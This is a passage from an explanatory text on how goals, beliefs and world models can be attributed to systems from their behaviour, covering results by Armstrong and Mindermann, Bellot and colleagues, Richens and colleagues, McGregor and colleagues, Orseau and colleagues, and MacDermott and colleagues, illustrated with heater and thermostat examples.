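| Room now | Action | Room next | *r* | *r*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | on | warm | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| cold | off | cold | 0 | 0 |
| warm | on | warm | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| warm | off | cold | 0 | 1 |

Under *r*′, switching the heater off earns more at every step. But a controller that maximises *r*′ over the long run still leaves it on, because a warm room now allows higher rewards later. An observer who watches the heater stay on can't tell *r* from *r*′. The difference matters if someone gives the inferred reward to a controller that looks only one step ahead, which keeps the heater on under *r* but never switches it on under *r*′.

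The assumptions about the system can also be wrong. If a system doesn't decide as the observer assumes, the method still produces a definite reward, but this need not be the system's own, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the observer left out. For example, an observer who doesn't know about the window may attribute a controller's long spells with the heater off to a dislike of heating.

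### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who doesn't know how rational the system is. They define a *planner* as any function *p* that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the system's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function (*p*, *R*) are compatible with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

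Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. The proof takes one line, since a planner that returns π whatever the reward function is will always do this.

Take a thermostat that switches on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Let *R* be 1 for each of those responses and 0 for the opposite ones. At least three pairs are compatible with what it does:

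| Planner | Reward | Cold room | Warm room |
|---|---|---|---|
| rational: picks the action with the highest reward | *R* | on | off |
| perverse: picks the action with the lowest reward | −*R* | on | off |
| indifferent: switches on when cold and off when warm, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | on | off |

The first row describes the thermostat as achieving its goal, the second as always failing to achieve its goal, and the third as having no goal. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't show which description is right. By contrast, an observer can remove some of the ambiguity in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning by seeing optimal behaviour in enough different environments.

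The ambiguity matters most to someone who wants to help the system achieve its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function compatible with the system's behaviour. Regret here is the gap between what the helper achieves and the best it could have achieved.

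Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to choose between compatible pairs. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any compatible pair already contains the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the pairs in the table, so all three are close to the shortest possible. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward also takes only a few lines, so a sensible account of someone's goals is about as simple as its opposite.

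They also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a person is much longer than these degenerate ones, because it has to record how strong each bias is. A person's susceptibility to anchoring, for instance, seems to vary between chocolate and wine.

"A few lines" stands for a constant that depends on the programming language. The full description of a thermostat's policy may be shorter than that constant, so the argument doesn't show much about thermostats. It is more persuasive when applied to people and large neural networks, because their policies take far longer to describe.

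Inspecting a machine's code can show how it works without settling what its goal is. Suppose an engineer finds that a controller contains a table of numbers and a routine that picks the action with the lowest number. She could call the numbers costs and the controller rational, or call them rewards and the controller perverse, and the code fits both descriptions. Engineers conventionally define a device's goal as whatever it steers towards, which rules out the second description. This convention is harmless for a thermostat, but applied to people it would count every mistake as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann object that failing to achieve a goal doesn't mean that one wanted to fail.

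Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as roughly rational or which goals are likely, and which the observer can't derive from behaviour. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they infer that people must share such assumptions. The definition of a planner applies to anything with a policy, and in the third row of the table the system has no preferences.

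### Predicting a system in a new environment

A modeller who is willing to assume more can infer more. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked what an AI system's past behaviour implies about what it will do in circumstances it has never met. They make three assumptions:

- The system behaves as if guided by a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that also determine what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a particular value.
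- It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model, and the observer can measure this utility.
- It is *grounded*: in the environment where the observer has watched it, its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision.

In the worked example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Patients fall into five equally common types, and neither the system nor the observer can tell which type a patient is. Two of the types naturally have a certain blood pressure, called level 1 here.

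| Patient type | Blood pressure at level 1 | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no |

A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. One causal model that fits all the earlier data predicts that treatment 1 will then work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Another model that fits equally well predicts 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. A system guided by the first model would choose treatment 1, and one guided by the second would choose treatment 0. The observer can't tell which model the system has.

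The data limit how much worse either treatment could be than the other. Types 1 and 4 have level 1, and treatment 1 works for both of them while treatment 0 works for one. The other three types have never been seen at that level, so a model could predict anything for them. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all three and treatment 0 works for all three, so treatment 1 works for 40% of patients and treatment 0 for 80%, a difference of −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, it works for 20% and treatment 1 for 100%, a difference of −0.8. Without data, either difference could be −1.

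To rule out a treatment, the observer has to show that its best case is worse than the other treatment's worst case. This is easier when the new circumstances were already common. Suppose that 90% of patients had been at level 1, and that the share of all patients who were both at that level and treated successfully was 80% under treatment 1 and 30% under treatment 0. In the new setting, treatment 1 would work for at least 80% of patients and treatment 0 for at most 40%, so the observer could be sure that the system would not choose treatment 0.

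If the system learns only that something about the patients' blood pressure has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour whether a system regards its decisions as fair, if fairness means that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

Some of the assumptions can be loosened, but this weakens the limits. If the system's model may be slightly wrong about the original patients, the limits of −0.4 and −0.8 in the example fall to −0.55 and −0.88. The system might also be pursuing a substitute for the measured outcome. If the two agree at least 90% of the time when a treatment works, the limits are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how they are related, both limits are −1 and the observer has learned nothing.

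Bellot and colleagues say that the causal model is only a mathematical representation of the system's decisions, and they make no claim about the system's cognitive architecture. But they do assume that the same model and utility will continue to guide its behaviour in the new environment. A system that had simply stored a good response for each kind of patient might meet all three assumptions in the old environment, yet behave in the new one in a way that fits no such model.

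### When a policy contains a model of its surroundings

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues try to derive an agent's world model instead of assuming it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term "world model" is still ambiguous. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the *transition probabilities*, which specify how likely each next state is given the present state and action.

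The result of Richens and colleagues complements planning and inverse reinforcement learning. A planner finds a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from an environment and a policy. Richens and colleagues find the environment from a policy and the goals it is given.

Their "agent" is a function from a history and a goal to an action. The goal is an input, like the setting on a thermostat's dial, so the system doesn't need goals of its own. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The system must be competent, meaning that its chance of success at every goal up to depth *n* is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The environment must have finitely many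 states, all visible to the system. It must be possible to get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states must not change over time.

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then work out every transition probability *P* from the policy alone, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the observer offers the system bets. Suppose a faulty heater warms the room 70% of the time. The observer gives the controller a choice of two goals: have the heater work at most *r* times in ten runs, or have it work more than *r* times. The controller's actions show which goal it is pursuing. The second goal is more likely to succeed when *r* = 6 (probability 0.65), and the first when *r* = 7 (probability 0.62). A perfect controller therefore switches from the second goal to the first at *r* = 7, and the observer can conclude that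 the heater works between about 65% and 74% of the time, a range that more runs would narrow.

The error bound shrinks as goals get deeper, even for a system that often fails. For the faulty heater and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.065 if the system is perfect and 0.092 if it achieves only half the best possible success rate. For rare events, the error can still be large compared with the event's probability.

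The result does not extend to systems that pursue only immediate goals. If the goal is a warm room at the next step, "on" is the best action whether the heater works 10% or 90% of the time, so an observer cannot infer the heater's reliability from the choice. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even partial information about the transition probabilities from a policy that is perfect only for immediate goals. An ordinary thermostat therefore need not contain a world model in their sense. They contrast this with the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, often cited as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. They object that, under this theorem, even a policy that always takes the same action would count as a model.

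An experiment tested the method on one very small, randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained systems failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved with depth at about the predicted rate. The theorem also requires full observation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to systems that see only part of the state or act randomly, and shows that a less general competence is enough.

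The theorem assumes much less about rationality than Savage's. His requires a full ranking of acts, while this one uses a policy, which specifies only what the system does. Richens and colleagues add that Savage's theorem might assign beliefs and utilities to a system that acts purely at random, without showing that it has learned anything. Engineers can also measure competence. But the theorem recovers the actual environment, not the system's own view of it. Recovering that view requires assuming that the system has a world model and acts almost optimally according to it, which brings back an assumption much like Bellot and colleagues'.

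A policy "contains" a world model if the policy determines one, much as a number determines its factors. A huge table listing the right action for every history and goal would contain a world model, even if the machine never used that model to plan. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They claim that the information is there, not that the system uses it for planning, and they make no deeper claim about what the system knows.

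## Ascribing a goal and beliefs to input-output behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning takes the environment as known, and Richens and colleagues take the goals as known. McGregor and colleagues treat both as unknown. They suppose a modeller knows what a system would do after every possible sequence of inputs, and ask which combinations of goal and beliefs would make that behaviour perfectly rational.

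### Describing behaviour without a mechanism

They describe behaviour with an object called a *transducer*, which records how a system's outputs depend on earlier inputs and leaves out everything that happens inside. Given a finite set of inputs and a finite set of outputs, a transducer consists of:

- a probability distribution over the outputs, which determines how likely each one is to come next;
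- a rule that assigns a new transducer to each pair of an input and a possible output. The new transducer describes the system's behaviour from the next step on.

At each step the transducer gives an output, takes an input and turns into the next transducer.

The heater policy "on when cold, off when warm" needs two transducers, ON and OFF. ON outputs "on" and OFF outputs "off", each with probability 1. Either transducer becomes ON after a cold reading and OFF after a warm one. The heater has to act before its first reading, so suppose it starts as ON.

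This definition explains transducers in terms of other transducers and never reaches a simplest case. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) makes it rigorous with *coinduction*, a method for defining and reasoning about infinite objects one step at a time. The paper also proves that a transducer is equivalent to a list of probabilities for output sequences given input sequences, in which no output depends on later inputs. A transducer from sensor readings to actions is therefore a policy in the sense used so far. ON and OFF need not correspond to any parts of the heater. Either a metal strip that bends as it warms or a large neural network could produce this behaviour.

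### A goal and an environment in one object

A *teleo-environment* is a transducer that takes the system's actions as inputs and outputs sensor readings. With each reading it also outputs a signal, ⊤ for success or ⊥ for no success. When a modeller couples a policy to a teleo-environment, both produce their outputs at the same time, and each then takes the other's output as its input, except that the policy never receives the success signal.

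Let S(π, ε) be the probability that ⊤ occurs at least once when policy π runs in teleo-environment ε. If no other policy has a higher S in ε, then π is optimal for ε, and ε is a *permissible* attribution for the system. We can then say without contradiction that the system believes its surroundings behave like ε and is trying to bring about ⊤ at least once, even if its real surroundings are nothing like ε. In terms of McGregor's definition of an as-if agent, the theory of rationality is "maximise the chance of at least one success", and ε specifies both the beliefs and the aim.

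### A host and a gambler

Here are two teleo-environments for the heater.

In the first, the weather makes a room cold or warm with equal probability at every step. Heating makes a cold room comfortable, and leaving the heater off lets a warm room cool to a comfortable temperature. The opposite responses make the room uncomfortable. A guest will come exactly once, after the first reading, with a probability of 0.1 at each step until the guest arrives. Success means the room is comfortable at that point.

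In the second case, a gambling machine displays the words "cold" and "warm" at random. The correct answer is "on" at the start and after "cold", and "off" after "warm". A single wrong answer shuts the machine down for good. While it is running, it pays out with probability 3/4 at each step, and a payout counts as success.

| Policy | Chance that the guest is comfortable | Chance of a payout |
|---|---|---|
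| on when cold, off when warm | 1 | 1 |
| always on | 1/2 | 27/28 |
| on or off at random | 1/2 | 6/7 |

The guest is certain to come eventually, and the heater responds correctly at every step, so the guest is certain to find the room comfortable. The heater also never gives the gambling machine a wrong answer, so it is certain to get a payout eventually. An always-on heater does nearly as well with the gambling machine because the machine will probably pay out before the first wrong answer. No policy can succeed with a probability above 1, so the heater's policy is optimal in both environments and both attributions are permissible.

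One attribution treats the heater as trying to keep people comfortable, and the other treats it as gambling, with no beliefs about temperature. Both imply the same action after every sequence of readings, so watching the heater for longer can't show which is correct. The two descriptions have little in common, whereas the alternatives in the classical representation theorems differ only by fairly simple transformations. The heater is perfectly rational on both accounts, which differ in the world it supposedly believes in. For Armstrong and Mindermann, by contrast, the ambiguity comes from doubt about how rational the system is.

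### Why optimality can't pick out the agents

Every system has at least one permissible attribution. In what McGregor and colleagues call the *doom* environment, every policy has a success probability of 0, so every policy is optimal. A modeller can therefore describe any system, including one that acts at random, as a rational agent that believes its situation is hopeless.

This attribution explains nothing, because it fits every possible behaviour equally well. A modeller might therefore require an environment in which the system's policy is the only optimal one. Such an environment *specifies* the policy, since anyone who knows the environment can work out exactly what the system will do. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy has a teleo-environment that specifies it if and only if the policy is deterministic.

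One half of the proof generalises the gambling machine. For any deterministic policy, we can build an environment that produces readings at random and gives success with probability 3/4 at each step as long as the system does what the policy prescribes. After any other action, it turns into the doom environment. That policy succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy has some chance of departing from it before the first success, and is then doomed, so its success probability is below 1.

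The payout has to be uncertain. If the machine were sure to pay out at the first step, the system could do anything afterwards without losing, and many policies would be optimal. Every reading must also remain possible as long as the system acts optimally, because its response to an impossible reading would make no difference.

A random policy can never be the only optimal one. Suppose a heater comes on with probability 0.7 at its first cold reading and otherwise stays off. Its policy is a mixture of two policies that differ only at that point, where one always turns the heater on and the other always leaves it off. The mixture's success probability is the weighted average of theirs, so if they succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 in some environment, the mixture succeeds with probability 0.74. At least one of the two always does as well as the average, so if the mixture is optimal, that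 policy is too.

McGregor and colleagues describe this as a kind of no-go theorem. Defining agents as systems that act optimally for some goal does not give us a special feature of behaviour by which to recognise them. Testing whether a system is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment only detects whether it behaves randomly. A clock and a program that prints the digits of π both pass because they are deterministic, while a chess program that chooses at random between equally good moves fails. A language model that samples its words at random also fails, but it passes once an engineer fixes the random seed, even though this hardly makes it an agent.

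Brafman and Tennenholtz found behaviour that no maximin model fits, because the utilities in their models depend only on the action and the state of the world. Here, success can depend on the whole history of readings and actions, so for any given behaviour a modeller can define an environment in which it succeeds. A useful test has to restrict the goals it considers or weigh them by plausibility, as Orseau and colleagues do when they compare agents and devices. The result then depends on those restrictions or weights.

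### Updating beliefs as if the goal were still open

So far the attribution covers only the start of the system's behaviour. A modeller also needs to know which beliefs to ascribe after the system has acted and received a new reading. An example from McGregor and colleagues shows that, for teleo-environments, updating the original beliefs on the action and the reading by Bayes' rule can give the wrong beliefs.

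At the first step, the system succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. Its sensors can't distinguish X from Y. Action A leads to success in X, and action B leads to success in Y.

| Next action | In X (probability 0.9) | In Y (probability 0.1) | Chance of at least one success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a second success | no success | 0.9 |
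| B | no further success | a first success | 1 |

An optimal system chooses B. But a modeller who updates by Bayes' rule on the action and the reading will ascribe to the system the belief that it is probably in X, where A leads to success. Given that belief, A has a 90% chance of success from now on and B only 10%, so choosing B looks irrational.

The beliefs fit the behaviour if the update is also conditional on the system not having succeeded yet. The modeller then ascribes to the system certainty that it is in Y, which makes B the right choice. A person in this situation could reason the same way. If they are in X, they have already succeeded and nothing they do matters, so they should act as if they were in Y.

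McGregor and colleagues call this rule *value-laden filtering*. In engineering, filtering means keeping beliefs up to date about something that changes over time. The rule is value-laden because it updates on the signal ⊥, which the system never receives and which may not have occurred. They prove that if a policy is optimal for ε, then after any action *a* and reading *s* that ε allows without success, the rest of the policy is optimal for ε updated on *a*, *s* and ⊥.

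The proof works by splicing policies together. If a different continuation would do better in the updated environment after some history, then a new policy could behave like the original but switch to the better continuation if that history occurs. The new policy would have the same chance of succeeding during the history and, if it hadn't succeeded by then, a higher chance of succeeding later. It would therefore do better overall, which contradicts the assumption that the original was optimal.

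A modeller who prefers ordinary Bayesian updating can keep it by replacing ε in the original attribution with an environment that behaves identically except that ⊤ never occurs a second time. This leaves every policy's success probability unchanged, so the system's policy is still optimal. In the example, the system now counts as believing that it is probably in X, where success is no longer possible, and as choosing B in case it is in Y. So the same system, after the same history, can count either as certain that it is in Y or as 90% confident that it is in X.

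Value-laden filtering is needed only because of how this framework defines success. In a POMDP, a reward already received doesn't make later rewards worthless, so ordinary Bayesian updating is enough.

### When limited memory breaks the updating rule

Few real systems are optimal among all possible policies, so McGregor and colleagues also allow the comparison to be limited to a restricted class, such as the policies that a machine with a given number of memory states could carry out. An attribution is then permissible if no policy in that class does better than the system's own.

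The proof by splicing still works if the spliced policy always belongs to the class, as it does for the class of all deterministic policies. The proof may not work for policies with limited memory, because a spliced policy has to store whether the relevant history has occurred.

One example is the absent-minded driver, a problem that Piccione and Rubinstein posed in 1997. In McGregor and colleagues' version, a motorway has infinitely many identical exits and the driver wants to leave at the second. The driver has no memory and can't tell how many exits have gone by, so the only available policies are to continue with some fixed probability *p* at every exit and otherwise turn off. To succeed, the driver must continue once and then turn off, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). This is highest at *p* = 1/2, where the driver succeeds a quarter of the time. A driver who always continues or always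 turns off never succeeds.

Tossing a coin at every exit is therefore the only optimal policy in this class, even though it is random. The earlier argument against random policies doesn't apply, because this policy isn't a mixture of other policies in the class. For example, a driver who tosses a single coin before setting off, to decide between always continuing and always turning off, never turns off at the second exit, whereas a driver who tosses a coin at every exit sometimes does.

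The updating rule fails too. If we ascribe the puzzle's goal and beliefs to the driver at the start, then once the driver has passed the first exit, value-laden filtering gives the belief that the next exit is the right one. Given that belief, turning off with probability 0.9 would do better than turning off with probability 0.5. But the driver can't remember passing an exit, so still turns off with probability 0.5. The updated attribution is therefore not permissible, even though the initial one was.

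The updating rule can also fail for machines with memory, even when the best policy is deterministic. McGregor and colleagues describe a task for machines with *n* memory states. The machine has to make a special opening move and afterwards copy whichever of *n* symbols it saw last. This takes *n* + 1 different moves, one more than the machine has memory states. They argue informally that its best policy is to repeat the opening move whenever it should copy the *n*th symbol. After the opening, however, another machine of the same size that almost always copies correctly would do better.

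Limited memory is a natural explanation for why a system falls short of the best possible policy. But a modeller who accepts it may have to give up the idea that the system's beliefs change sensibly over time, which is a large part of what people usually mean by having beliefs.

### Reading beliefs off internal states

A related approach starts from a system's internal states. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines a *machine* as a set of internal states, a set of inputs, and the probability of moving to each state given the present state and the input. An *interpretation map* ψ assigns to each internal state *y* a probability distribution ψ(*h* | *y*) over hidden states *h* of the world. This distribution counts as what the machine believes when it is in state *y*. The modeller also attributes to the machine a model κ of how the world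 works. Under this model, κ(*h*′, *s* | *h*) is the probability that the world moves from *h* to *h*′ and produces the input *s*.

The modeller can't choose ψ and κ freely, because the beliefs have to change as Bayes' rule requires. Whenever input *s* can take the machine from state *y* to state *y*′, the following *consistency equation* must hold:

ψ(*h*′ | *y*′) = Σ*ₕ* κ(*h*′, *s* | *h*)·ψ(*h* | *y*) / *P*(*s* | *y*)

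*P*(*s* | *y*), the numerator summed over all *h*′, is the probability of the input *s* under the beliefs ascribed to the machine in state *y*. If this probability is zero, the equation imposes no condition, so the machine may react in any way to an input it supposedly considers impossible.

Suppose a counter in a heater goes up by one after each warm reading and down by one after each cold reading. A modeller interprets it as trying to work out whether the house is well insulated or draughty, and assumes that two thirds of the readings will be warm in a well-insulated house and one third in a draughty one. A count of *n* stands for the belief that the odds in favour of good insulation are 2ⁿ to 1. At a count of 3, the odds are 8 to 1. Another warm reading is twice as likely if the house is well insulated, so Bayes' rule raises the odds to 16 to 1. The count rises to 4, which stands for those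 odds. A cold reading halves the odds and lowers the count by one, so the interpretation is consistent.

Other interpretations are also consistent. If the modeller assumes that the counter expects 90% warm readings in an insulated house and 10% in a draughty one, a count of 3 stands for odds of 729 to 1. Virgo and colleagues point out that nobody can choose between such interpretations by examining the machine's internal dynamics alone. Consistent beliefs may still be wrong. For example, if the sensor sits next to an oven, the counter will climb even in the draughtiest house.

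Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which the world has only one hidden state and there is nothing to learn. But consistency, unlike optimality, rules out all other interpretations for many machines. Suppose some input could take a finite machine from its current state to any of its states. If the machine's beliefs allow for that input, all those states must represent the same posterior belief, so its beliefs never change. More generally, a finite machine can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some of its transitions are impossible.

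### A timer that solves a POMDP

The counter has beliefs on this interpretation, but it has no goal and takes no actions. Biehl and Virgo (2022) add both in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. Their machine has an output for each internal state, and the modeller interprets the machine using a POMDP, including rewards that the machine never observes. For the interpretation to hold, the beliefs must satisfy a version of the consistency equation in which the machine's actions can affect the world, and the output in every state must be an optimal action for the belief assigned to that state.

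The timer that could replace the POMDP controller for the heater provides a test. Here are its states, with the beliefs a modeller can assign to them:

| State of the timer | Belief that the window is shut | Output |
|---|---|---|
| last step: heater on, room warm | 0.9 | on |
| last step: heater on, room cold | 0.1 | off |
| one step later | 0.18 | off |
| two steps later | 0.244 | off |
| three steps later | 0.295 | off |
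| four steps later | 0.336 | on |

These are the beliefs that the original controller reached by Bayes' rule, and after each step the timer moves to the state that matches the updated belief. The timer is also on exactly when the belief is above 0.3, as the optimal policy requires. It therefore meets both conditions and solves the POMDP just as well as a controller that calculates the probabilities.

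Biehl and Virgo propose using the word "agent" for the pair of a machine and a POMDP. The timer together with this interpretation is then an agent, but the timer alone isn't. They claim that agents of this kind are rational and have beliefs and goals, but they don't claim this of all agents. Oddly, their version of the consistency equation also allows a modeller to interpret a machine with no outputs as believing that it influences the world, in which case its "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

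This approach requires the modeller to know how the machine works inside as well as what it does. It also requires exact Bayesian updating, so a system that only approximates Bayes' rule has no interpretation of this kind under the model it approximates, however good the approximation. This requirement excludes many systems that people would most like to interpret.

### Beliefs for anything that regulates

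*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses interpretation maps to repair the 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. It replaces probabilities with sets of possibilities, so a belief is the set of environment states that the regulator doesn't rule out.

The observer first chooses a *good set*, the combinations of system state and environment state that count as acceptable. For a thermostat, these could be all combinations in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. A system is a good regulator if some non-empty part of the good set is closed, meaning that once the system and its environment are in it, they never leave. Suppose a thermostat switches the heater on at 20 degrees or below and off at 21 or above. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step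 when it is off. The combinations "on at 20" and "off at 21" then form a closed part, because each leads to the other.

Based on these combinations, the thermostat counts as believing that the room is at 20 degrees when it is on and at 21 when it is off. A larger closed part, which also contains "on at 19" and "off at 22", gives the thermostat vaguer beliefs. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can ascribe updating beliefs to every good regulator in their sense, whether it regulates its environment or its own internal state.

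The theorem allows the beliefs to be trivial, so it holds even for the many machines robotics researchers have built that do their tasks with no apparent model of their surroundings. As a result, it applies to far more systems than the 1970 theorem but is much less informative about each one. The observer chooses the good set and the closed part, and Virgo and colleagues stress that the resulting norms and beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system.

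### No way to rank the attributions

The framework of McGregor and colleagues also leaves out the form of beliefs. A person can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. In a teleo-environment the two beliefs are the same, because they are true in the same circumstances. This problem resembles that of logical omniscience for external knowledge and has a similar answer, which is that attributing a belief to a system implies only that the system acts consistently with the belief, not that it reasons about it. But McGregor and colleagues think a theory would need to represent such differences to explain patterns of delay and error in a system's behaviour.

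They regard the lack of a ranking as a crucial gap. Dennett held that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others, but the framework does not reflect this. It counts the heater as a host, as a gambler and as an agent that believes it is doomed, and provides no way to judge whether one description is more natural or useful than another. Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that information from outside the system, such as a designer's intentions or an evolutionary history, might favour one interpretation. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, which they say they have only begun to study.

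## Deciding when an agent description is the better one

McGregor and colleagues' framework doesn't rank the agent descriptions that fit a heater or give a reason to prefer any of them to the plain rule "on when cold, off when warm". A modeller can choose by comparing how well the descriptions predict the heater's behaviour, or by changing what the heater's actions do and seeing whether it then acts differently.

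### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues compare predictions. Their modeller watches a system that receives inputs *x* and gives outputs *y*, and draws up two lists of hypotheses. One contains devices, and each device *d* is a rule that gives the probability of every output after every history. The other contains utility functions, and each utility function *u* comes with the policy π*ᵤ* that a nearly rational system with that utility would follow. Every hypothesis has a weight *w*, which the modeller sets in advance. The modeller then works out how probable each list makes the observed outputs:

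*M*(device) = Σ *w_d*·*d*(*y* | *x*)

*M*(agent) = Σ *wᵤ*·π*ᵤ*(*y* | *x*)

If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device))

"Nearly rational" means the system picks one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The modeller doesn't have to know ε, because the method averages over every value from 0 to 1.

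Suppose a heater switched on after each of five cold readings and off after each of five warm ones. The list of agents contains one goal, a comfortable room, and by that standard the heater made the best choice all ten times. An agent with this goal would do so with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all values of ε. Let a device be a pair of probabilities, one for switching on after a cold reading and one after a warm reading. The probability of the same behavior, averaged over all such pairs, is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36. The probability that the heater is an agent is therefore 0.77.

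Another modeller might list only the four fixed rules the heater could follow, with a weight of 1/4 each. One of them fits perfectly, so *M*(device) is 1/4 and the probability that the heater is an agent drops to 0.27. The thermostat was Dennett's borderline case, and here the list of devices determines whether the model favours calling it an agent.

To avoid hand-picked lists, one could include every possible program and give a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler programs count for more. But some of those programs contain a planner, which works out what an agent with a given goal would do. Any agent can then be rewritten as a device by adding the planner's code, so the agent description can never beat the device description by more than the penalty for that code's length. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which lowers the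 weight of devices that contain a planner. But the agents' own planning is still not penalised, so almost everything may then look like an agent. To correct for this, they propose lowering the agents' weights, for example to 2^(−2ℓ), but it is hard to see why that would be the right amount.

### A triangle in a grid

The test case for the method is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The candidate agents have the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The candidate devices react to the last move and to whatever is in the next cell, which can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 10¹⁴ fixed rules. The devices can also deviate from a rule at random.

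The scores in the table are negative logarithms of the probability of the whole path, so lower scores are better.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | almost 0 |
| turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | almost 0 |
| went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
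| reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | almost 1 |
| moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The route to the blue balloon shows that a system can plan badly and still count as an agent. The balloon was hard to reach, and no simple reactive rule would have led there either.

The result for the wall-follower is less informative than it looks, because every goal on Orseau and colleagues' list was a balloon. They argue that the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" removes any temptation to say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but the experiment never compared that rule with a wish to avoid walls.

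The method can give a high probability to a description that fits poorly, because it assumes that one of the two lists must be right. For the random path, it gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. Yet treating all four moves as equally likely at every step gives a score of 138.6 for 100 steps, which is better than the score of either description.

In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned around and went to another. When agents had to keep the same goal throughout, the agent score was 92.1 and the device score was 64.5. Lower scores are better, so the triangle counted as a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to change goals with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. This lowered the agent score to 30.3, and the same path now counted overwhelmingly as an agent's.

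### How much better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random choice rather than with a list of devices. Their measure, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better a utility function predicts a system's actions than chance does.

A utility function alone doesn't predict how often a system will make mistakes. For each average utility that the system could achieve, they therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. Between them, these policies cover every level of competence without adding any other assumptions. The score is based on whichever of them best predicts the actual policy π:

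MEG(π) = max E[Σ (log π′(*D*) − log(1/*n*))]

Here π′ ranges over the most random policies, *D* is the action taken, and *n* is the number of actions available. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, π′(*D*) is the probability of the action given what the system observes, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

Suppose a heater has two settings, and at each reading one makes the room comfortable (utility 1) while the other doesn't (utility 0). The heater chooses the better setting 90% of the time. For a single decision, the most random policies choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where a higher β means greater competence. The better setting then has probability *e*^β / (*e*^β + 1). Predictions are best when this equals 0.9, which makes β about 2.2. With logarithms to base 2, this policy scores 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1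 log₂ 0.1 = −0.47 on average. Choosing at random scores −1, so the heater's goal-directedness is 0.53 bits.

| How often the heater chooses the better setting | MEG for one decision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 0% | 1 bit |

The result in the last row is deliberate, because a heater that always picks the worse setting is no more likely to be doing so by accident than one that always picks the better. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give negative scores to systems that do worse than chance. Orseau and colleagues' method also treats the two heaters alike, since it averages over values of ε up to 1.

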